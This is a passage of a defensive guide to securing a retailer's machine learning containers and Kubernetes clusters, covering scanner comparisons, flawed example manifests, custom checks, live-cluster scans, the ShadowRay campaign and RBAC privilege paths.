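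| Step | Findings left | What the step could wrongly discard |
|---|---|---|
| Remove irrelevant packages | 380 | A compiler that a machine learning library uses while the service runs |
| Keep severe findings that have a fix | 90 | A moderate flaw under attack, or a severe flaw with no fix yet |
| Keep findings in code the service loads | 12 | A flaw in the photo library, if nobody uploaded a photo during the test |

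The first step sets aside 120 findings, mostly in kernel headers and build tools. Deleting those packages is safer than hiding their findings. If the service then fails its tests, at least one of the packages was relevant.

The second step sets aside 290 findings. Before this step, the team should compare all 500 findings with the lists of exploited flaws, so that it doesn't set aside a flaw attackers are using just because its score is moderate. It should list severe flaws without a fix separately, because there may be another way to reduce the danger, such as switching off photo uploads. It should also review findings without a score separately, since they could still be severe.

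The third step sets aside 78 findings, but that number depends on how thoroughly the test exercises the service. The test should cover photo uploads, error handling, startup and shutdown. Even a program that the service never loads can be dangerous, because an attacker who breaks in through another flaw may be able to run it and exploit its flaw to gain root privileges.

The team can check the whole process by reviewing a random sample of the 488 discarded findings. If it reviews 60 and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5%, or about 24 of the 488.

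The 12 remaining findings should come first, but the other 78 severe ones also have fixes. If the next routine rebuild installs those fixes anyway, rebuilding may take less time than proving that each flaw is harmless.

### More scanners or less noise

Kapelinski and colleagues recommend at least two vulnerability scanners with different databases, which gives the team more findings to sort. Zhou and colleagues want scanners to discard findings in code that the program doesn't use.

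The retailer can follow both recommendations by merging the scanners' results before filtering them. It should budget for filtering before a second scanner, though, because another 200 findings won't make the image safer if nobody reads the first 500. The exception is when the first scanner can't read one of the image's package types, since filtering can't recover flaws that the scanner never reported.

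How much a second scanner adds depends on the packages. Grype reported 5,615 vulnerabilities and Trivy 5,555 from accurate package lists across the four languages in Zhou's study. For Python alone, the counts were 148 and 109, a much larger relative difference. The retailer can record which findings came only from the second scanner and how many led to a fix. If none lead to a fix over several months, it can run that scanner less often.

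For secrets, the Docker Hub results suggest that time spent validating hits will do more good than a second scanner with equally broad patterns.

### Patching, a smaller base image or fewer packages

Patching, or installing a fixed version, is usually the right remedy for a flaw in code that the service needs, such as the photo library. The team should rebuild the image with the new version and redeploy it instead of changing the running container. An update can break something else, especially if a GPU library works only with certain versions, so the service's tests have to pass before the team redeploys.

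Rebuilding on a smaller base image removes many unneeded packages at once and avoids future findings in them. *An Effective Docker Image Slimming Approach* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an image in which the project's code took up 319 bytes and the base environment took up 1.1 gigabytes. The base contained vulnerable copies of Git and Python that the project did not need.

Alpine is a popular small base, but it uses a different C library from Debian, and many GPU libraries won't run on it. Scanners can also miss flaws in Alpine images. On 20 popular Alpine-based images, Trivy found only 11 of the 78 flaws on Bufalino's reference list and Grype found 19, partly because the list includes packages that may be vulnerable but nobody has tested. If the retailer moves from Debian to Alpine and its findings fall by 80%, some of the drop may come from flaws the scanner missed. A smaller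 Debian image is the safer choice for the retailer's assistant.

Removing unused packages can shrink the image further, but it is riskiest with tools that decide what to keep based on a short test run. Han and colleagues describe how, if no client connects to a server during the run, one such tool, Slim, removes the `ls` command even though the server needs it. Their own tool analyses the source code instead and made images up to 61.4% smaller, but they designed and tested it for Node.js projects. *A Soundness and Precision Benchmark for Java Debloating Tools* (2025) warns that removing needed code can create new vulnerabilities by changing how a program behaves.

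The retailer should start by rebuilding on an updated, smaller Debian image without compilers or kernel headers. It can then scan the result, sort the remaining findings and patch the urgent ones. If it wants to remove more packages, it should uninstall them through the package manager. This keeps the package records accurate for the next scan and shows which other packages depend on the one being removed.

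## Checking Kubernetes configuration files before deployment

An up-to-date image can still do damage if its manifest gives it too many permissions. The manifest sets the user a program runs as, the host directories it can open and the service account it uses. A configuration scanner checks these settings against a list of rules while the manifest is still in the repository, so engineers can correct mistakes before deployment.

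### How a scanner applies a rule

The scanner first parses the manifest into a tree in which every setting has a path, such as `spec.template.spec.containers[0].image`. It then reads the `kind` field to identify the type of object and selects the rules for that type. Each rule looks up one or more paths and compares the values there with the values it requires. The report lists each broken rule, usually with a severity and the path.

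The *Kubernetes Queries List* for KICS, an open-source scanner from the security company Checkmarx, has rules against all three weaknesses in the retailer's first manifest: the image tag, the missing non-root setting and the missing service account. Kubernetes uses a default when a setting is missing, so a rule has to account for that default. The rule on root also has to check the security settings of both the pod and the container, because the container's override the pod's. If neither sets a user, the image determines which user the container runs as, and a scanner that reads only the manifest can't check the image. It may therefore flag a pod whose image already runs as a non-root user.

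Many teams write their manifests as Helm charts, which are templates that produce manifests from a set of values. KICS renders a chart first and then applies its Kubernetes rules to the rendered manifests. If the scan uses the chart's default values and production uses others, the scan is weak evidence about the production configuration. The retailer should render the chart with its production values and scan that output.

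Related files belong in the same scan because a role, the binding that grants it and the job that uses it may be in different places. Even then, a service account may have additional permissions from roles already on the cluster, and only a scan of the live cluster can find those permissions.

### Where the rules come from

Many rules come from published hardening guidelines. *A Comparison of Kubernetes Compliance Standards and Configuration Scanners* (Krieger, Gierlinger and colleagues, 2026) compares eight of these guidelines. Some also cover build pipelines and image registries, so the researchers counted the items that concern Kubernetes itself.

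| Guideline | Publisher | Items | Items about Kubernetes itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIS Kubernetes Benchmark 1.12 | Center for Internet Security | 131 | 131 |
| Kubernetes STIG | US Defense Information Systems Agency | 91 | 88 |
| Two security checklists | The Kubernetes project | 76 | 60 |
| Kubernetes Security Cheat Sheet | OWASP | 53 | 24 |
| Guidance for containers | Payment card industry's standards council | 49 | 31 |
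| IT-Grundschutz APP.4.4 and SYS.1.6 | German Federal Office for Information Security | 47 | 15 |
| Threat Matrix for Kubernetes | Microsoft | 35 | 22 |
| Kubernetes Hardening Guide | US agencies NSA and CISA | 34 | 23 |

The CIS Benchmark is the most widely used security guide for Kubernetes. Experts from the US non-profit that publishes it draft each recommendation by consensus. The NSA/CISA guide mostly describes general strategies, with concrete settings in an appendix. Kubernetes also has its own Pod Security Standards, which define three levels. "Privileged" allows everything, "baseline" forbids well-known dangerous settings such as mounting host directories, and "restricted" also requires containers to run as a non-root user. A label on a namespace makes the cluster enforce one of these levels there.

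After merging duplicates, Krieger and colleagues had 190 recommendations: 99 concern the control plane (the programs that manage the cluster), 34 concern the worker machines, and 57 are policies on matters such as access rights, pods and networks. A scanner can check policies from manifests, but it needs access to the cluster for most of the rest. According to its documentation, *CIS Kubernetes Benchmark*, the small scanner pipeline_check covers only the policies in section 5 of the Benchmark because sections 1 to 4 require a live cluster. A report of "CIS compliance" based on files alone therefore leaves out most of the Benchmark.

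The researchers found no contradictions between organisations, but they found one within the Kubernetes project. Under one of its checklists, the memory limit should be no higher than the amount requested, and under the other it should be no lower, so setting the limit equal to the request satisfies both.

Guidelines also change, and scanners may be slow to incorporate the changes. KICS's list still includes a high-severity rule requiring PodSecurityPolicy, a feature that Kubernetes has removed. The security company Wazuh uses version 2.0.1 of the CIS Benchmark, while the comparison used 1.12. Auditors should state in their reports which benchmark version they applied.

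### Ten scanners on 241 manifests

Krieger and colleagues then tested ten scanners that read files without a cluster. They took 67 recommendations from the guidelines and added 12 from their own experience. None of these 79 concerned the control plane. They started from secure manifests and introduced one flaw at a time, often in several variants, which gave 241 manifests. Every scanner ran with its default settings.

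| Scanner | Rules | Coverage | Access rules (26) | Pod security (33) | Network (5) | Secrets (2) | Admission (2) | General (11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KICS | 142 | 54.4% | 12 | 22 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Trivy | 169 | 53.2% | 10 | 25 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Polaris | 44 | 51.9% | 7 | 23 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Kubescape | 262 | 43.0% | 3 | 20 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Checkov | 113 | 38.0% | 5 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
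| Terrascan | 35 | 31.6% | 1 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| KubeLinter | 63 | 30.4% | 2 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Snyk | 45 | 27.8% | 5 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| kube-score | 39 | 25.3% | 0 | 11 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Kubesec | 22 | 24.1% | 2 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The numbers in brackets are the recommendations tested in each category. The paper's caption calls them manifests, but they add up to 79, not 241. The top three scanners covered 43, 42 and 41 of the 79 recommendations. Polaris came third with 44 rules and Kubescape fourth with 262, so the advertised number of rules is a poor guide to a scanner's coverage. No scanner flagged a namespace without a pod-security label. Terrascan's developers have archived the project, which makes it a poor choice for a new pipeline.

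In this test, a scanner received full coverage credit for a recommendation if it caught any one variant of the flaw. With about three manifests per recommendation, a scanner could miss most of the flawed files and still score well. However, an alarm counted only if its path matched that of the planted flaw. Using default settings may also understate what scanners can do, since some ship with optional checks switched off.

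Krieger and colleagues summarise accuracy with the F1-score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision isn't listed separately, but if recall equals coverage, it can be calculated from the published coverage and F1-score. This gives about 100% for KICS (F1-score 0.705) and Trivy (0.694), 68% for Polaris and 55% for Kubescape. Precision near 100% is easier to achieve on manifests that are secure apart from one planted flaw, because there is little else to flag.

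### Results on real files

In *On Prescription or Off Prescription?*, Shamim, Hu and Rahman tested five scanners on 544 files from one company and 33 open-source repositories. Two of the researchers read every file and marked violations of 53 CIS recommendations for Amazon's managed Kubernetes service. No scanner averaged more than 43% precision or 38% recall on either set of files.

The precision figures understate the scanners' precision. They appear to be plain averages over the recommendations, with a zero wherever a scanner found nothing, even if it has no rule for that recommendation. A missing rule therefore lowers the average, as a false alarm does. For privileged containers, which have almost no isolation from the host, Checkov, Kubescape, KubeLinter and Trivy raised no false alarms in either set.

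Kubescape also detected less than its code and documentation suggest. Shamim and colleagues found support in them for all 53 recommendations, but the tool's average recall on violations was 23% for the company's files and 17% for the open-source projects' files.

The same study recommends combining scanners. KubeLinter and Checkov together had a recall of 40% on the company's files and 59% on the open-source ones. Using all five scanners raised recall to 53% and 65%, but lowered precision from 43% to 32% on the company's files and from 42% to 27% on the open-source ones. These figures shouldn't be compared with the results for single scanners, because the researchers must have calculated the two sets differently. Trivy's recall on the company's files drops from 38% alone to 24% in combination with another scanner, which can't happen if the alarms are simply pooled.

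The retailer already uses Trivy for its images. If it adds Polaris, the two tools together would cover at least 46 of Krieger's 79 recommendations (58%), even if their findings overlap as much as the category counts allow. KICS and Polaris would cover at least 48. The difference is too small to justify replacing a tool the team already knows.

### Severity ratings that disagree

A container's root file system is writable unless the manifest makes it read-only, and an intruder can use that write access to change the program's files or add tools. Kubesec rates a writable root file system as "information", while kube-score rates it "critical". Krieger and colleagues converted all ratings to a scale from 0 to 10, where these became 0.1 and 9.5. The exact numbers depend on the conversion, but the tools' original ratings already differ widely.

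The nine scanners that give ratings rated 61 of the 79 recommendations between them. For 20 of those, the highest and lowest ratings were at least 5 points apart, and for nine, the gap was more than 7. Ratings differed most for container security settings, by 7.5 points on average, and least for access rules, by 2.6.

Three Kubernetes security specialists also scored each recommendation with the Common Configuration Scoring System, a 2010 method from NIST. Kubescape's scores were closest to theirs, differing by about 1.4 points on average. Terrascan's scores typically differed by 1.7 points, but it overrated some flaws and underrated others, so its average nearly matched the specialists'. On average, kube-score rated flaws 2.5 points higher than the specialists did, and Kubesec rated them 2.6 points lower. The researchers treat the specialists' scores as a baseline for comparison, not as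 the truth.

As with image scanners, what passes a severity threshold would depend on the tool, so it is better to choose the blocking rules one by one and list them by identifier. Scanners share CVE numbers for vulnerabilities but have no common identifiers for configuration flaws, so a team that uses two scanners has to match their rules by hand.

### A fine-tuning job with five flaws

Suppose an engineer at the retailer writes this manifest for the monthly fine-tuning run:

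```yaml
apiVersion: batch/v1
kind: Job
metadata:
  name: finetune
  namespace: training
spec:
  template:
    spec:
      serviceAccountName: finetune
      restartPolicy: Never
      containers:
      - name: trainer
        image: registry.example/finetune:2.0
        securityContext:
          runAsUser: 0
        env:
        - name: AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY
          value: "EXAMPLE-ONLY"
        volumeMounts:
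        - name: records
          mountPath: /data
      volumes:
      - name: records
        hostPath:
          path: /srv/training
---
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  name: finetune
  namespace: training
rules:
- apiGroups: ["*"]
  resources: ["*"]
  verbs: ["*"]
```

A role binding, left out here, gives the role to the job's service account. The namespace has no network policy.

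**The job runs as root (user 0).** In Krieger's test, the scanners covered pod security better than any other large category, from 11 of 33 recommendations for kube-score to 25 for Trivy. In real files from the company, three scanners each found two of the three root containers that Shamim and colleagues had marked, but only 3% or 4% of their alarms were correct. The scanners probably flagged every container whose manifest didn't rule out root, while the researchers marked only those with clear signs of it. Setting `runAsNonRoot: true` in the manifest of every container that can run without root removes the flaw and most of the false alarms.

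**It mounts a host directory.** This is also a pod security flaw, so the same counts apply. But the published counts are by category, so they don't show that Trivy would catch this mount. KICS lists separate rules for host mounts, for sensitive directories and for write access to them. The job should use a persistent volume instead. If the records must stay on the host's disk, the mount should cover one directory and be read-only.

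**It holds a cloud key in an environment variable.** Kubescape and Polaris caught violations of both recommendations on secrets. KICS, kube-score, KubeLinter and Trivy each caught violations of one, and the other four tools missed both. But in the company's files, Kubescape found none of the 37 violations of CIS's rule on secrets in environment variables, while Checkov found 30% and KubeLinter 35%.

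Part of the confusion may come from mixing up two problems. CIS prefers secrets in files, even over environment variables that only refer to a secret stored in Kubernetes. The retailer's engineer has done something worse by writing the key into the manifest, where anyone with access to the repository can read it. Fairwinds, the company behind Polaris, says the scanner's checks for sensitive content ignore environment variables that only refer to a stored secret. The retailer should test its scanner on both cases, run a secret scanner on its manifests as well, and revoke the key.

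**Its role allows any action on any kind of object in the namespace**, because of the three asterisks. KICS did best on access rules, with 12 of 26 recommendations (46%). The paper's text states that no scanner exceeded 40%, which doesn't match its own counts. Shamim and colleagues found nine files with wildcard roles across both sets. Trivy caught five of them without a false alarm. The other four scanners caught none, although three of them have a rule for wildcard roles.

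This is the most dangerous of the five flaws because anyone who takes over the job can read every secret in the namespace and create new pods, including pods that mount other host directories. A training program rarely needs the Kubernetes API, so the retailer can delete the role and set `automountServiceAccountToken: false`.

For programs that do need access, logs of their activity can help to write a narrower role. *KubeGuard* (Sgan Cohen, Malul and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that gives these logs and the existing manifest to a language model, which proposes a tighter version for an engineer to review. In the researchers' own tests on two applications, the reduced roles had an F1-score of 0.953 with GPT-4o and 0.808 with Llama-3.1-8B, but a team can run the Llama model without sending its logs elsewhere. Logs from an ordinary week may not include rare tasks such as restoring a backup,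 so a role based on them could block those tasks.

**It has no network policy.** Without one, a pod can usually connect to any other pod and to the internet, so malicious code in the job could send the training records anywhere. No scanner caught more than two of the five network recommendations, and six, including KICS and Trivy, caught none. It is unclear why KICS caught none, since it lists a rule for pods without a proper network policy. A missing object has no path to match, which may have caused trouble in the scoring.

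KICS rates the first, second and fifth flaws medium and the other two low, so none of the five would stop the job in a pipeline that blocks only high-severity KICS findings. The pipeline might still stop the job for another reason, such as the job allowing privilege escalation.

The retailer can write its own rules for what the scanners miss. Polaris accepts rules in JSON Schema, a standard way to describe what a data file must contain, and Fairwinds' *Custom Checks* explains how to require one object in the presence of another. These two rules require every namespace to have a pod-security label and a network policy:

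```yaml
checks:
  podSecurityLabel: danger
  networkPolicyPresent: danger
customChecks:
  podSecurityLabel:
    successMessage: Namespace has a pod-security label
    failureMessage: Namespace needs a pod-security label
    category: Security
    target: Namespace
    schema:
      type: object
      required: [metadata]
      properties:
        metadata:
          type: object
          required: [labels]
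          properties:
            labels:
              type: object
              required: [pod-security.kubernetes.io/enforce]
  networkPolicyPresent:
    successMessage: Namespace has a network policy
    failureMessage: Namespace needs a network policy
    category: Security
    target: Namespace
    schema: {}
    additionalSchemas:
      networking.k8s.io/NetworkPolicy: {}
```

The scan has to include the namespace's manifest. The first rule accepts any level, even "privileged", so a reviewer still has to read the value. With "restricted", the cluster would reject the fine-tuning job because it uses a host mount and runs as root. The second rule checks only that a policy exists. The policy may apply to no pods or allow all traffic, and it has no effect if the cluster's network software doesn't support policies.

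### Training jobs and model servers as custom resources

The fine-tuning job above uses the built-in kind `Job`. Machine learning teams often use custom resources instead, which are kinds of object that an add-on defines. The add-on includes a controller, a program that watches for these objects and creates their pods. For example, Kubeflow has a `PyTorchJob` for training on several machines, and the model-serving system KServe has an `InferenceService`.

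A scanner can miss every flaw in a file that defines a custom resource. A `Job` has its container settings under `spec.template.spec.containers`, but a `PyTorchJob` has them under `spec.pytorchReplicaSpecs.Worker.template.spec.containers`, with a second copy for the master. A rule that checks only the first path finds no containers in a `PyTorchJob` and reports no problem. An `InferenceService` may not contain the container settings at all. It can name just a model format and a storage location, and the controller gets the rest from elsewhere in the cluster.

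Krieger and colleagues report no results for custom resources, so the scanners' documentation is the best available evidence:

- KICS reads some custom resources. Checkmarx's *KICS* (2025) lists Knative, which runs web services, and Crossplane, which manages cloud infrastructure, among its supported platforms. The list doesn't include Kubeflow, KServe or Ray, another system for distributed training.
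- Polaris covers any controller when it scans a running cluster, according to Fairwinds. It starts from the pods and follows their ownership records back to the object that created them. The company's post on version 1.0 warns that the component that checks objects as they enter the cluster covers only a fixed set of kinds. For files, a custom rule can target any kind by name.
- Trivy also accepts custom rules. Trivy's *Custom Checks* explains how to apply a rule to Kubernetes files, and an example in the older Trivy's *Custom Policies* selects objects by their `kind` field.

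The most thorough method is to let the controller create the pods in a test cluster and scan those. If the test cluster has no GPUs, pods that request one will wait without ever starting, but their settings are already complete:

```sh
mkdir -p pods
kubectl get pods -n training-test -o name | while read -r pod; do
  kubectl get -n training-test "$pod" -o yaml > "pods/${pod#pod/}.yaml"
done
[ -n "$(ls pods)" ] || exit 1
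trivy config pods/
```

The check before the last line stops the script if the controller created no pods. This scan also covers anything the controller or other add-ons put into the pods, such as extra containers, which a scan of the original file can't find. The test cluster needs the same add-on versions and settings as production, or its pods may differ from those in production. The team still has to scan roles and network policies separately, because they aren't part of a pod.

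A custom rule gives an earlier warning because it runs on the original file. This one requires every group of machines in a `PyTorchJob` to run as a non-root user:

```yaml
checks:
  trainingNonRoot: danger
customChecks:
  trainingNonRoot:
    successMessage: Training pods require a non-root user
    failureMessage: Training pods may run as root
    category: Security
    target: kubeflow.org/PyTorchJob
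    schema:
      type: object
      required: [spec]
      properties:
        spec:
          type: object
          required: [pytorchReplicaSpecs]
          properties:
            pytorchReplicaSpecs:
              type: object
              additionalProperties:
                type: object
                required: [template]
                properties:
                  template:
                    type: object
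                    required: [spec]
                    properties:
                      spec:
                        type: object
                        required: [securityContext]
                        properties:
                          securityContext:
                            type: object
                            required: [runAsNonRoot]
                            properties:
                              runAsNonRoot:
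                                const: true
```

The rule checks the pod's settings, which a container can override, so the retailer needs a second rule that rejects `runAsNonRoot: false` in any container. It also needs similar rules for host mounts and keys, and must repeat the whole set for each additional kind of resource. Custom rules can also stop working without an error. For example, newer versions of Kubeflow's training software use a kind called `TrainJob`, which a rule for `PyTorchJob` doesn't check.

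Some workloads need an exemption. For instance, a program that manages the GPUs on each machine may have to run as root and mount host directories. Polaris lets engineers exempt a workload from one check or from all of them by adding an annotation to its manifest. Anyone who can edit the manifest can switch off the checks, so a second person should approve each exemption, and an auditor should search the repository for these annotations.

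The retailer can test whether a scanner handles a custom resource by scanning a copy of the file with `runAsUser: 0` added. It should keep one such flawed file for each kind it uses and scan them all in every pipeline run. If a flawed file passes, the pipeline should stop, because a clean result for the real files of that kind would not be evidence that they are safe.

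## Checking the running cluster and the machine learning services on it

A cluster can be unsafe even when every manifest in the repository passes its checks, because the files don't fully describe what is running. An engineer fixing an outage may open a port from the command line and forget to close it. Kubernetes and its add-ons fill in settings that a manifest leaves out. An account may hold several limited roles that together allow far more than any one of them. Other teams may have installed software whose manifests are in another repository, or in none.

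The command `kubectl diff -f manifests/` compares the retailer's files with the live objects of the same names, which reveals manual changes. It doesn't show objects that no file describes. To find those, the team has to list everything in the cluster and ask who installed any that have no file.

### What a live scan reads

A live scanner can request every stored object from the Kubernetes API, including the roles and defaults that a file scan can't detect. It can also read settings on the machines themselves, such as those of the kubelet, the program that starts pods on each machine. A network scan tests which ports respond. Few tools do all of this. *Using kubeaudit, kube-bench, kube-hunter, and Trivy in Kubernetes*, a guide by the hosting provider TransIP, uses kubeaudit to check workloads, kube-bench to compare machines with the CIS Benchmark, kube-hunter to look for network weaknesses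 from inside a pod, and Trivy to scan both manifests and the cluster.

A live scan covers only what exists when it runs. The pods of the retailer's monthly fine-tuning job may be gone by the time a weekly scan starts, so the team should run one scan while the job is active.

In *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Kubernetes Environments*, a study from the training organisation SANS, Trecek (2026) deployed ten deliberately vulnerable manifests on Amazon's managed Kubernetes service. He ran tools against the same flaws in five scenarios, some on the repository files and some on the live cluster. Combining the approaches gave a broader view of the risks, and he recommends using several tools and checking both code and cluster continuously. His manifests followed OWASP's list of ten Kubernetes risks, whose 2022 edition includes outdated cluster components and inadequate logging, which a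 scanner can't detect from a workload's manifest. A test with ten planted flaws can measure whether a tool recognises a type of problem, but not how many false alarms it raises in an ordinary cluster.

The best figures for a cluster in daily use come from *Dynamic Application Security Testing for Kubernetes Deployment* (Shamim, Hu and Rahman, 2025). The researchers, whose comparison of scanners on manifest files is described in the previous section, ran three tools on a company's production cluster with five worker machines, 53 namespaces and 2,421 objects.

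| Violation of a CIS recommendation | Kubescape | Trivy | kube-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing security settings on pods and containers | 263 | 1,277 | – |
| Service account token in a pod that doesn't need it | 397 | – | – |
| Containers that may run as root | – | 233 | – |
| Access to secrets | 99 | 25 | – |
| Permission to create pods | 54 | – | – |
| Namespace without a network policy | 47 | – | – |
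| Kubelet accepts anonymous requests | – | – | 1 |
| All violations, including others | 1,482 | 1,955 | 5 |

The paper's headline figure of 3,442 violations is the sum of the three totals, so it counts some problems more than once. Nobody checked which findings were correct. Where two tools had a rule for the same problem, they often counted it differently, as they did for access to secrets.

kube-bench found little, but four of its five findings concerned machine settings that neither of the other tools reported. Kubescape reported the fifth, a firewall setting, five times and kube-bench reported it once. Since the cluster had five worker machines, kube-bench may have run on only one of them. The retailer should run it on every machine. It should also read the items that kube-bench leaves for manual review, because Shamim and colleagues note that most CIS recommendations require it. The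 absence of a violation may only mean that nobody has looked.

The company's cluster ran Kubernetes 1.24, an old version, so a newer cluster may have different weaknesses. The paper's account of which rules each tool supports is also unreliable, because its text lists pod security among the categories Trivy doesn't cover, yet Trivy reported 648 pod security violations.

### Notebooks, experiment trackers and schedulers

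Suppose the retailer's data scientists write code in notebooks and record each training run in MLflow, an experiment tracker. They schedule the monthly run with Apache Airflow and spread the training over several machines with Ray. Most of these services are designed to run code that users submit, so an attacker who gets past the login, or finds that there isn't one, may not need another flaw to run their own code.

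Rahman, Skjellum and Zhang (2025), in *An Exploratory Study of Security Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Deployment Projects*, examined 149 published vulnerabilities in 12 open-source projects of this kind. They found 25 critical and 43 high-severity flaws, together 46% of the total. They also sorted the flaws by consequence:

| Consequence | Share of the 149 flaws |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 62.4% |
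| Injection of malicious content | 10.7% |
| Exposure of sensitive information | 9.4% |
| Redirection to the wrong destination | 4.7% |
| Denial of service | 4.0% |
| Faulty authentication | 2.7% |
| Sessions that don't expire | 2.7% |
| Ineffective secrets, such as tokens | 2.0% |
| Incorrect provisioning | 0.7% |
| Incorrect display | 0.7% |

These classes overlap, since faulty authentication can also give somebody unauthorised access. Two researchers classified the flaws independently and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.63, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample came from GitHub's advisories for projects found through a web search, so it leaves out commercial services such as Amazon SageMaker.

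One of the critical flaws was a default in Airflow that gave all users unnecessary privileges through its API. The developers changed the default to deny everyone, which protects new installations, but a configuration file that still contains the old value can keep the API open after an upgrade. An image scanner would miss this because the version number is new.

JFrog's *Machine Learning Bug Bonanza* reports that MLflow had 15 critical CVEs in two years and Jenkins, a long-established build server, had two. JFrog attributes such differences to the immaturity of machine learning software, although more attention from researchers would also raise the count. JFrog found nearly two dozen flaws in 15 machine learning projects, and some of these flaws let attackers take over model registries (The Hacker News, 2024). An attacker who controlled the retailer's registry could replace the fine-tuned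 model after it had passed every test, so the server should load a model only if its digest matches that of the tested model.

As well as looking up versions, the team should try to use each service without logging in, both from outside the cluster and from an ordinary pod in another namespace. It should then log in as a user with the fewest rights and try to start a job or open another user's experiment.

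### ShadowRay

Ray accepts programs through its job interface and runs them on the cluster, and for years it required no login to do this. Ray's security documentation warns that anyone who can reach the ports of its dashboard, jobs or client services can run any code they like.

Attackers began exploiting exposed Ray clusters in late 2023, in a campaign that the security company Oligo reported in March 2024 and named ShadowRay. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reports that the attackers had compromised thousands of servers, mined cryptocurrency on them, and stolen secrets and data. Ray's maintainers dispute that the weakness, CVE-2023-48022, is a vulnerability, because they designed Ray for a closed network and expected users to isolate it. There was therefore no fixed version to install, and a team that ignores image findings without a fix would have dismissed this one while attackers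 were exploiting it.

In early November 2025 Oligo found different attackers abusing the same interface, possibly since September 2024. They used Ray's scheduler to spread to every machine in a cluster. On 5 November GitLab removed the repository they used to distribute their software, and by 10 November they were working from GitHub. Lumelsky and Elbaz count more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand in the earlier research, but their post also describes the growth as tenfold, which would put the starting number nearer 20,000. Some of the exposed servers are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and an exposed server is not necessarily compromised.

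Ray has had a token login since version 2.52, but it was initially off by default. A GCVE (2025) advisory treats that default as a vulnerability, CVE-2025-34351. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns the login on by default for local clusters, and version 2.61 extends this to all clusters. In 2.59, starting a head node without a token produces a warning but leaves the cluster open. In any version with the login, the setting `RAY_AUTH_MODE=disabled` turns it off, so the team should search its manifests and scripts for that line as well as check the version number.

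The token also has limits, because every machine and user of a Ray cluster shares it, it never expires, and it crosses the network over unencrypted HTTP. To shut out one former employee, the retailer would have to restart the cluster with a new token. Ray's guide describes how KubeRay, the Kubernetes operator for Ray clusters, can generate and distribute the token. From version 2.55, Ray can also use Kubernetes RBAC to control access, which makes it easier to remove one person. With either method, the retailer should keep Ray off the internet and allow connections only from the pods that need it.

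### How attackers use a stolen service account

Anyone who can read the service account token in a pod can act as that account. Unit 42's *Understanding Current Threats to Kubernetes Environments* describes how this led to the theft of millions in cryptocurrency from an exchange in mid-2025. Unit 42, the research team of the monitoring software vendor Palo Alto Networks, links the intrusion to the North Korean group Slow Pisces, also known as Lazarus.

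| What the attackers did | What made it possible | What the retailer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Took over a developer's computer by phishing | The developer had an open, privileged cloud session | Who holds standing rights in production |
| Started a pod in the production cluster | The session allowed it | Who can create pods there |
| Took a management account's token from the pod | An automation system's account had broad rights | What each account can do |
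| Read secrets, reached other namespaces and left a backdoor in a production pod | RBAC didn't confine the account | Roles that cover every namespace |
| Entered the cloud systems behind the exchange | Credentials from the cluster worked there | Cloud rights that a pod can obtain |

None of the steps inside the cluster depended on unpatched software, so a vulnerability scan would have found nothing for the exchange to fix. Removing rights from one automation account could have stopped the attack at the third step.

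Unit 42 also reports that 22% of cloud environments in 2025 had suspicious activity that may indicate token theft. That figure is based on the vendor's own alerts, which are not confirmed thefts.

A stolen token is less useful to an attacker if it expires soon. *Kubernetes attack surface explodes* (van Klinken, 2026) states that tokens are typically valid indefinitely, but Unit 42 describes this as the historical behaviour. The retailer can check the expiry date in one of its own tokens and search for old tokens stored as secrets, which may have no expiry date. Expiry doesn't help while the attacker still controls the pod, because Kubernetes keeps putting fresh tokens there. It is therefore still safer not to put a token in a pod whose program doesn't need one.

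### Working out what one account can do

RBAC only adds permissions. A role lists permitted actions, and a binding gives the role to an account or a group, either in one namespace or across the cluster. For an account a:

permissions(a) = union, over every binding that includes a, of the role's rules within the binding's scope

Rules can only grant permissions, so a strict binding doesn't limit what a broader one allows. The team also needs to include bindings to groups, such as all service accounts in a namespace, because these apply to an account without naming it.

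Kubernetes can do this calculation. The following loop lists the permissions of the retailer's notebook account in each namespace:

```sh
account=system:serviceaccount:research:notebook
kubectl get namespaces -o name | while read -r ns; do
  echo "== ${ns#namespace/}"
  kubectl auth can-i --list --as="$account" -n "${ns#namespace/}"
done
```

The result covers only direct permissions. Anyone who can create a pod can normally choose any service account in that pod's namespace and gain its permissions. Suppose the notebook account can create pods in the `training` namespace. Suppose also that an account there, `pipeline`, can create pods in `serving`, where another account can read the customer database's password. A person with a notebook can then get the password in two steps, although none of the notebook account's roles grants access to it.

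To find such paths, the team starts with a set that contains only the notebook account. It adds every account in each namespace where a member of the set can create pods, and repeats this until the set stops growing. The notebook can effectively use every permission held by any account in the final set. Permission to create a `Job` or a `PyTorchJob` counts as permission to create pods. Permissions to read secrets, issue tokens, impersonate accounts or grant roles can also add accounts to the set.

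The calculation leaves out the cloud provider's permissions. If the cloud platform lets the `pipeline` account read a storage bucket, that permission appears in the provider's settings, not in RBAC. The attackers who breached the exchange did their most costly damage after leaving the cluster.

Operators need particular attention because they often run under powerful accounts. An operator is an add-on whose controller manages other software, as KubeRay does for Ray. *OperTraitors* (Yakim, 2026) presents a free tool from Palo Alto Networks that uses a language model to compare an operator's documented purpose with its RBAC permissions, and then gives the operator a risk score. The tool found abandoned and overly permissive operators in OperatorHub, a public catalogue, and a high-severity flaw in IBM's Turbonomic platform (CVE-2026-6389).

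A high score is a reason to read the roles, but it doesn't prove there is a flaw. KubeRay has to create pods to work, and a language model can misread the documentation or miss a legitimate need. The retailer may still be able to confine an operator to the `training` namespace. It should delete unused operators, along with their accounts and bindings.

### GPU software on the host

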